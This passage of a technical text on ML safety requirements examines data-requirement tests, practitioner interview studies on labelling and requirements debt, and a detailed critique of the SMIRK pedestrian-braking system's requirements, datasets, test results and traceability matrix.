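The size cases would miss some errors in the tool. If a programmer mistakenly set the limit at 9,500 or 10,500 images, the tool would still give the expected result in all seven cases. Tests with 9,999 and 10,000 images would catch both mistakes. The three passing cases all come from the same equivalence class, so two of them add little.

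The size rule also compares the number of annotated images with the total, whereas the requirement is for full annotation, so an image with half its pixels labelled could count as annotated. Suppose a team has 12,500 images, and 1,500 lack annotations because the scenes were too dark for the labellers. The dataset fails, but if the team deletes those 1,500 images, the remaining 11,000 pass, and the model will be worse at night. Abbaspour and colleagues present such a fail as a sign that images missed the annotation process. This signal is useful only if the team annotates the images instead of deleting them.

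The occlusion requirement is weaker than its test cases. It states that the dataset "shall include" pedestrians with occlusion up to the 70% limit, so one fully visible person would satisfy it. The test cases require every sample to be within that limit, but a dataset in which nobody is hidden would also pass them. A car is more likely to miss people who are half hidden, so a safety engineer would want a minimum number of samples with occlusion between, say, 40% and 70%.

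Labellers also can't measure occlusion to a tenth of a percent. With the car camera described earlier, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 275 pixels at 50 metres, so 0.1% is about a quarter of a pixel. The labeller has to estimate the hidden part anyway. The last case in the table, an incorrect figure of 70.0%, can fail only if another person knows the right figure, so inspectors have to check the measurement even though a script can apply the limit. Ranges such as 50% to 70% would suit the precision labellers can achieve.

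A dataset that passes all these tests has the required size, and its recorded occlusion values are within the limit, but it may still contain no pedestrians at night. The justification report addresses whether 10,000 is the right number.

Abbaspour and colleagues found a similar pattern in the evidence published with four public driving datasets (KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X). All four had explicit evidence for integrity (controls against corrupted data) and traceability, but only partial evidence for accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Evidence that the training and test data were independent was partial for KITTI and absent for the others. These ratings describe the documentation, so the labels may be better than the evidence for them. A team that reuses one of these datasets would still have to inspect the labels itself, count how often each condition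 appears and look for overlaps between training and test data.

### What practitioners report

Many data requirements are never specified precisely enough to check. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight people at companies that build critical systems and two academic researchers. Six of the ten described missing requirements on the variety of data, or missing criteria for completeness. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another recalled an instruction to collect data under varying weather conditions and asked, "What does that mean?" A team can count the images taken in darkness, but it can't check that count unless the requirement specifies a number.

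Five of the ten interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One contrasted the failure rates that ISO 26262 gives for hardware with its "completely process oriented approach" to software. Training the labellers and recording that they were trained fits that approach, which may be why the stop-sign example uses it as evidence. The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, but that document also leaves the thresholds to developers, so they still have to answer the question about darkness.

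*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025; RE stands for requirements engineering) reports more recent interviews with 20 people at six companies and four research organisations about the rules they give to labellers. Gaps in the rules for rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. Participants were unsure, for example, whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One said that labellers may differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object.

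Unclear labelling rules undermine the inspection, because the error-rate calculation assumes that each label is either right or wrong. Before the main inspection, two people should separately check the same 299 labels. If they disagree about five, a rate of 1.7%, the team can't use their verdicts to show an error rate below 1% and has to clarify the rules first.

Money and time also limit the checks. One participant described a cut in manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. Whether 5% is enough to measure the error rate depends on the number of labels. For 52,000 labels, 5% is 2,600, far more than the 299 needed. For a batch of 1,000, it is only 50, and even if all 50 are correct, the team can conclude only that the error rate is below about 6%. Neither 5% nor 10% is enough to remove most errors. If 520 of the 52,000 labels are wrong, checking 10% will find about 52 of them. The team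 should therefore set a number of labels to check in each batch instead of a percentage, and relabel the whole batch if the sample fails.

Labelling rules change during a project, and participants reported trouble keeping track of the changes. One told Saeeda and colleagues, "We couldn't trace which annotation version caused which issue". If the rule on construction workers changes halfway through, batches labelled before and after the change will contradict each other, and an inspector who applies the current rule will count the old labels as errors. Participants proposed recording which version of the rules each batch followed. Saeeda and colleagues also describe version-controlled guidelines as typical practice, so either companies differ or they don't always follow their own policies.

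A companion paper, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, lists the same 20 participants and sorts labelling errors into 18 types. A team can use the types to choose its checks. A script can find missing attributes and sensor readings whose times don't match. Counting can expose selection bias, such as a shortage of rainy or night scenes. Wrong classes and badly drawn boxes need inspection. Other types concern how people work, such as labellers not knowing what their labels are for, and no check on the finished data will reveal these directly. The researchers dropped any error that came up three times or fewer in the interviews, but a rare error can still be dangerous, so a team should add its own to the list.

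A passed check can also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" for the backlog that builds up when teams change a system without updating, validating and tracing its requirements. Participants described new sensors with a different resolution, range or field of view, and Saeeda and Abraham conclude that these changes don't always reach the test documents. They also describe a validation backlog, in which software updates arrive faster than teams can confirm that the system still meets its requirements. The study mostly covers requirements on the whole perception system and discusses data only briefly, but a new camera would invalidate the stop-sign team's check of DR1.

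Researchers in Gothenburg conducted all these interview studies, mainly with people in the European car industry. The researchers did not inspect any datasets, so the studies are better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they do.

Saeeda and Abraham suggest that companies keep a register of validations they still have to repeat. For the stop-sign team, an entry might record that the supplier has changed the lens and that DR1 needs checking again, along with the version of the dataset that last passed. To write this entry, the team has to know which requirements depend on the lens.

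## Tracing requirements from hazard to dataset in a pedestrian braking system

SMIRK is a published system in which outsiders can trace such dependencies from a hazard to individual images. It brakes automatically for pedestrians, but only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe how a group of Swedish companies and research institutes built it over two years and wrote its safety case with AMLAS. They believe this is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its authors.

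The code, images and test results are public. Socha, Borg and Henriksson, in *SMIRK*, offer the software for research on testing and requirements, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, forbids its use in real vehicles. *PCICF* (2025), which presents a framework for classifying situations in which people cross in front of a vehicle, extends SMIRK's images into a new dataset called MoreSMIRK. According to AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, the extension adds 104 sequences with several pedestrians. These fall outside SMIRK's safety case, because its data requirements allow only one pedestrian per image.

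### From a missed pedestrian to a 7% limit

SMIRK has a camera and a radar. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

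The ODD is deliberately limited to a car driving at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The project partners identified two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the partners call ghost braking. The driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. One system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" leads to a requirement to identify pedestrians, and the "only if" leads to a requirement to reject objects unlike the training data.

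The table follows the missed pedestrian down to a measurement.

| Step | Content | Label in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake | Missed pedestrian |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | SYS-SAF-REQ1 |
| ML safety requirement | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar gives less than four seconds to collision | SYS-ML-REQ1 |
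| Performance limit | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | SYS-PER-REQ2 |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian in the ODD | DAT-COM-REQ2 |
| Generated data | 8 human figures × 616 scenarios = 4,928 scenarios | Data generation log |
| Test slice | Verification images with the pedestrian less than 50 metres away | S2 |
| Result | 0.18% missed by the pedestrian detector, 3.2% with the anomaly detector added | Verification results |

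The weakest step is from the ML safety requirement to the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues took the idea for this limit from an earlier study, and the matching target of 93% accuracy within 80 metres from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They then confirmed by testing that SMIRK could reach 93%. This shows that the target is achievable, but not that a car that meets it is safe enough. Pai's derivation for the taxiing aircraft starts from a permitted failure rate, but Borg and colleagues give no such derivation.

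The 50-metre figure also appears in the study from which SMIRK took most of its requirements. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) consider a car approaching a crossing at 60 km/h. They assume that comfortable braking takes off about 20 km/h per second and conclude that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. But a car slowing at this rate stops in three seconds and 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in three seconds only if it did not brake. The extra 25 metres could be an allowance for 1.5 seconds of reaction time, or the calculation could have left out braking. The larger figure is on the safe side, but anyone adapting the requirement to another speed needs to know which explanation is right.

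### Removing the word "sufficient"

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 17 requirements, ranging from detector performance to labels. Borg and colleagues reused the three on labels and adapted the others to their simulated road. They replaced the word "sufficient" in the completeness requirements to make them more specific, which made the requirements stricter in some cases and looser in others.

| Subject | Crossing study, 2020 | SMIRK, 2022 | Effect |
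|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A sufficient range of factors | The complete range | Stricter |
| Pedestrians | A sufficient range | All types in the ODD | Stricter, and easy to count |
| Distance | A sufficient range, up to what the decision software needs | All distances from 10 to 100 metres | Measurable |
| Occlusion | A sufficient range of levels | Different levels | Looser, since two levels would do |
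| System failures | A sufficient range of examples | A range of examples | Looser |

The word "sufficient" at least means someone has to argue that the range is wide enough. Replacing it with "different levels" lets a dataset with one fully visible person and one slightly hidden person pass without any argument. A number would have been better than either wording.

SMIRK also kept the data requirement on system failures without the robustness requirement it was derived from. In the crossing study, that robustness requirement is for the detector to keep working despite defined component failures, such as a scratched lens. SMIRK's ODD also excludes dirt on the sensors. None of the parameters in the published scenarios describes a camera fault, so none of the generated data helps meet the data requirement.

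Borg and colleagues also added requirements of their own. One covers the pedestrian's pace, from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and another covers every angle from which the camera can see an upright person. Others limit each image to one pedestrian and cover non-pedestrian objects.

### From requirements to scenarios

Scripts generate all the images, which lets a reader compare each requirement with the exact values that the project chose. Each of the eight human figures appears in the same 616 scenarios:

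- crossing from the left or the right, at four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances (2 × 4 × 7 × 10 = 560);
- walking or running parallel to the road, towards the car or away from it, at four speeds and seven positions across the road (2 × 4 × 7 = 56).

Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The simulator records ten images per second and marks the pixels that belong to the pedestrian, so a script can draw every box without a human labeller.

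The requirement includes pedestrians who stand still, but the four scripted speeds are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. To show that the data meet the requirement, Borg and colleagues use a plot of box shapes. The variety of widths and heights indicates moving arms and legs, and so both walking and running, but the plot cannot show whether anybody stood still.

The practical effect of this gap may be small. The pedestrian detector processes one image at a time, so a pedestrian's speed affects it only through posture. At least three of the later system tests include a stationary pedestrian, and SMIRK detected the pedestrian in each. But Borg and colleagues describe a person standing in the road as a difficult case for some detection systems, and they could have closed the gap by adding a speed of zero to the list.

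The requirement to include all types of pedestrian has a different weakness. The project took its list of types from the simulator's catalogue of human figures, not from observations of traffic. The images come from the same catalogue, so they were almost certain to meet the requirement, even though the catalogue has no female road workers or girls.

### Who appears in which dataset

The project assigned each of the eight figures to only one of AMLAS's three datasets. The images vary so little that a detector tested on a figure from its training data would largely be tested on copies of its training images.

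| Dataset | Human figures | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The detector therefore never saw a child or a construction worker in training. Borg and colleagues checked age and gender across all eight figures together, which are 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women. They compared these shares with Swedish accident statistics, in which people under 20 account for 12% of pedestrian deaths and 27% of pedestrian accidents. The whole collection passes the check, but the development data contain no children. If the age requirement is meant to make the detector work equally well for children, it has to apply to the training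 data.

A team following the 2021 guidance would have found this problem, because it would have had to check each of the three datasets. Meeting the guidance would have been difficult, however, because the catalogue has only one child and one worker, and putting them in the development data would have left none for verification. The project needed more pedestrian figures, or a written explanation of why three adults in ordinary clothes were enough.

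### What the tests found

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests. Within 50 metres, the pedestrian detector alone missed the pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%. With the anomaly detector added, the count rose to 2,927, or 3.2%. (The 2,972 in another table of the paper is the count for 80 metres.) Excluding images without a pedestrian raises the second rate to about 3.4%, still well under 7%.

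The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. If the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK ignores the object. On the verification images within 80 metres, this reduced false detections from 330 to 23, below the limit of 0.1% per image. It also added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for every false detection it removed. The limits on false detections and missed pedestrians both apply to the complete component, so the results with the anomaly detector are the relevant ones.

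The average of 3.2% hides a large difference between the three figures. This table counts misses at all distances.

| Figure | Missed by the pedestrian detector | Missed with the anomaly detector added |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the misses of the child occurred more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. But the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses of the construction worker, all within 50 metres. Each pedestrian figure appears in about 29,000 images within that distance, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of them.

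Borg and colleagues do not calculate this rate. They examine the children in detail, as the most troublesome group, and conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. SMIRK does meet the 7% limit on average. But it is also required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and if the 7% limit applies to each type of pedestrian, SMIRK fails for road workers.

Whether a second result passes depends on whether one uses the written requirement or the test report. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, SMIRK must not miss the pedestrian more than once. The test report allows failures in 3% of sequences instead of 1%. The complete component failed in 2.3% of the verification sequences, so it met the test report's limit but violated the written requirement. The requirement and the test have the same label, so tracing by label alone would not expose the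 difference.

The project then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios. SMIRK braked in all 25 as soon as the radar gave less than four seconds to collision, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian who started 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK met its requirement to start braking, but the car had hardly slowed when it hit the pedestrian, and the impact would probably have killed a real person.

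### Reading the traceability matrix

A traceability matrix is a table that shows which requirements in one set are linked to which in another. SMIRK's matrix lists the ML safety requirements, including those on performance and robustness, in 12 rows and the data requirements in 19 columns. A mark in a cell means that the data requirement at least partly addresses the ML safety requirement.

The text lists 20 data requirements, but the matrix omits the one that calls for both positive and negative examples, meaning images with and without a pedestrian. In most images, everything around the pedestrian already serves as a negative example, so Borg and colleagues added this requirement partly to forestall questions from safety assessors. But they also report that adding images with a cylinder was essential for the detector to tell pedestrians from simple shapes. The requirement therefore affects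 ghost braking, and someone using the matrix to look up that hazard's data requirements would not find it.

At the other extreme, the general requirement to identify pedestrians has a mark in 18 of the 19 columns. All those links are defensible, but if the requirement changes, the matrix shows an engineer only that almost everything may need review.

The row for the 7% limit has one mark, for the requirement to include all types of pedestrian. The row for the 93% accuracy target has five, for pace, angle, distance, occlusion and system failures. The rows share no marks, although both targets depend on how many pedestrians SMIRK misses. The 7% limit applies within 50 metres, so it depends on how many images show people within that range. It also depends on the labels, since the tests count a detection only if its box overlaps the labelled box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

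The four robustness requirements, which cover the whole ODD and the pedestrian's pose, size and appearance, have identical rows with seven marks each, though one would expect size to depend mainly on distance and appearance mainly on the types of pedestrian.

The matrix lists two performance requirements as unrelated to the data. That is correct for the requirement on software speed, but not for the one on five consecutive images, which can't be tested on separate photographs. SMIRK's scripts produce sequences at ten images per second, so the data are suitable, but no data requirement requires them to be sequences. A later team could replace the videos with single images and still satisfy every data requirement.

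The test plan has an error of the same kind. It links the test slice of partly hidden pedestrians to the requirement on viewing angles instead of the one on occlusion. The project defines a hidden pedestrian as one whose box touches the edge of the image, because the ODD contains nothing else that could hide them. In this slice, the pedestrian detector missed 165 of 1,031 people (16%), and the complete component missed 226 (22%). The detector also missed 165 people in total within 50 metres, probably in the same images. Someone looking for tests of the occlusion requirement would find none under its label, and so would miss the condition in which the detector performs worst.

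Project members reviewed Borg and colleagues' documents in two formal inspections, in which each reviewer first looked for faults alone. The organisers then used the overlap between reviewers to estimate how many faults remained. If one reviewer finds ten faults and another finds eight, with four in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so an estimated six remain. The method assumes that reviewers search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Comparing a list of speeds with a requirement in another section is harder than spotting an unclear sentence, so the estimate may be too low for broken links.

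A more useful matrix would contain a short reason and a check in each cell instead of a mark. For the 7% limit, the entries could be:

| Data requirement | Why the 7% limit depends on it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All types of pedestrian | SMIRK may miss types that are rare or absent in training | Count each type in each dataset |
| Distance | The limit applies within 50 metres | Count images within 50 metres |
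| Occlusion | Most of the detector's own misses are at the image edge | Count images in which the box touches the edge |
| Labels | A wrong box can turn a detection into a miss | Inspect boxes for distant and partly visible people |

### Where the trace stops

SMIRK contains both ordinary software and neural networks, so a reader can compare the two kinds of tracing within one system. A Python class called Radar Logic calculates the time to collision and compares it with four seconds. An auditor can trace that limit from the requirement to the comparison in the code, then test it with objects 3.9 and 4.1 seconds from collision. If the project changes the limit to five seconds, a programmer changes one number, and the effect is predictable.

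No part of the pedestrian detector corresponds to the 7% limit. As with the stop-sign detector, no group of its about 7.5 million parameters corresponds to a data requirement, so nobody could find which ones to change if SMIRK missed too many road workers. The trace therefore runs from the hazard through the requirements to the images and ends there. The only further connection is a measurement of the trained model.

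Auditors of ordinary software can also look for code that no test has run. For the most critical programs, they use measures such as modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Gauerhof and colleagues note that such measures do not apply to neural networks. Each image passes through every layer of the network, so a test with one image runs practically all the code but shows almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

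Auditors also cannot search a network for behaviour that serves no requirement, as they can with code. Apart from moving clouds, the background in SMIRK's images hardly varies, so a detector could learn to classify anything that breaks up the green of the fields as a person.

Engineers can trace a few numbers in the finished component to their origin. The pedestrian detector reports an object only if its confidence is at least 0.448, a value the developers chose to keep false detections within the 0.1% limit on part of the development data. The anomaly detector's error threshold, 0.004, comes from the number of unfamiliar objects in the same images. If someone changes the false detection limit, the developers know which number to recalculate. Engineers can also trace requirements to single lines in the scripts that generate the images. A team that films real roads has no such scripts, so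 it has to rely on the metadata for each image.

### From a failure back to a requirement

Even a trace that ends at the dataset helps when a component fails, because it gives engineers an order in which to look for the cause. Suppose that a vehicle with SMIRK's requirements repeatedly fails to brake for road workers. The engineers can ask:

- Does the ODD include road workers? It does, since they are in the list of pedestrian types.
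- Does a data requirement cover them? It does, since the data must show all types.
- Do the data meet it? The whole collection does, but the development data do not.
- Did the tests measure it? They did, but the pass mark applied to the average of all three figures.

Given these answers, the requirement should be corrected to apply to each dataset, and the 7% limit to each type of pedestrian. The second correction would have revealed the problem before release.

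The anomaly detector learned from three adults in ordinary clothes, so it probably rejects the worker because the clothing is unfamiliar. The engineers still have to test this explanation, which they could do by adding a second worker figure to the development data, retraining both networks and running the same verification images again. If the detector still rejects the worker, the cause is something else, perhaps the error threshold.

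System tests alone might not have exposed the failure. The project ran eight, consisting of four planned scenarios and a slightly altered copy of each, and SMIRK passed them all. Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK never accepts it again, so misses are likely to affect whole encounters. If SMIRK failed in 9% of encounters with the worker, it would still have a 47% chance of passing eight independent tests.

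If the system instead missed a woman in road worker's clothing, the same questions would lead to a different fault. The required list of pedestrian types came from the simulator, which has no such figure, so the data meet the requirement without one. The requirement is wrong, and the engineers have to replace the simulator's catalogue with a list based on the people who use rural roads.

Gauerhof and colleagues show that a team can use the same questions before release. They compared the JAAD dataset with their requirements and found no running pedestrians, no fog and no pelican crossings, a British type with traffic lights. Most of the pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres. They then measured a trained detector's miss rate, averaged over different rates of false detections. It was 47% for unobstructed people 50 to 75 pixels tall and 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. Small figures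 are harder to detect whatever the data, so the shortage of distant pedestrians is only a likely cause. But the developers can use the unmet distance requirement to decide what to collect first.

### Raising the speed limit

Tracing also shows which evidence remains valid after a requirement changes. Suppose the project wants SMIRK to work at 90 km/h instead of 70. The figures below are calculated from the published requirements and results, with an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s² for full braking on a dry road.

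In four seconds, the car covers 78 metres at 70 km/h and 100 metres at 90 km/h. A pedestrian running towards it at 15 km/h adds 17 metres, so the radar could trigger the pedestrian detector at up to 117 metres. The four-second threshold can stay because the car needs only about 39 metres to stop, so the Radar Logic code and its tests don't need to change.

Four of the performance requirements apply within 80 metres, and that distance must rise to about 120 metres. The 7% limit currently applies within 50 metres. At 70 km/h, the car can stop in 24 metres, which leaves 26 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to spare. To keep the same 1.4 seconds at 90 km/h, the limit must apply within about 73 metres.

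The new distances extend the required image range from 10–100 metres to 10–120 metres, so the scripts need two more starting distances. That adds 916 crossing scenarios, 112 for each of the eight figures and 20 for the other shapes. The project also has to rerun the 448 scenarios in which people move parallel to the road, because their paths now start or end farther away. The rules for boxes and the balance of men, women and children stay the same.

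Before generating any of this, the team can check its existing results. The verification images go up to about 100 metres, and over that whole range the complete component produced 533 false detections in 208,884 images, or 0.26%, against a limit of 0.1%. Beyond 80 metres, it also missed the child in 24% of the images. Almost all the false detections are boxes around the distant child that overlap the labelled box too little. They would not cause ghost braking, but they show how little image detail the network has at that distance. With SMIRK's camera, a child 1.2 metres tall is only about 12 pixels high at 90 metres.

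The obvious remedy is a sharper camera, but that would require many more changes. Every image must match the format of the car's camera, so the project would have to regenerate all the scenarios, retrain both networks, reset the two thresholds and repeat every test of the model. In a simulator, this mostly takes computing time, but a team using real footage would have to film again.

The published matrix would not have shown the project how much retesting the new camera required. The image format column has only one mark, in the row for the general requirement to identify pedestrians. An engineer who looked up the camera there would find no performance requirement to retest, although the camera affects all of them.
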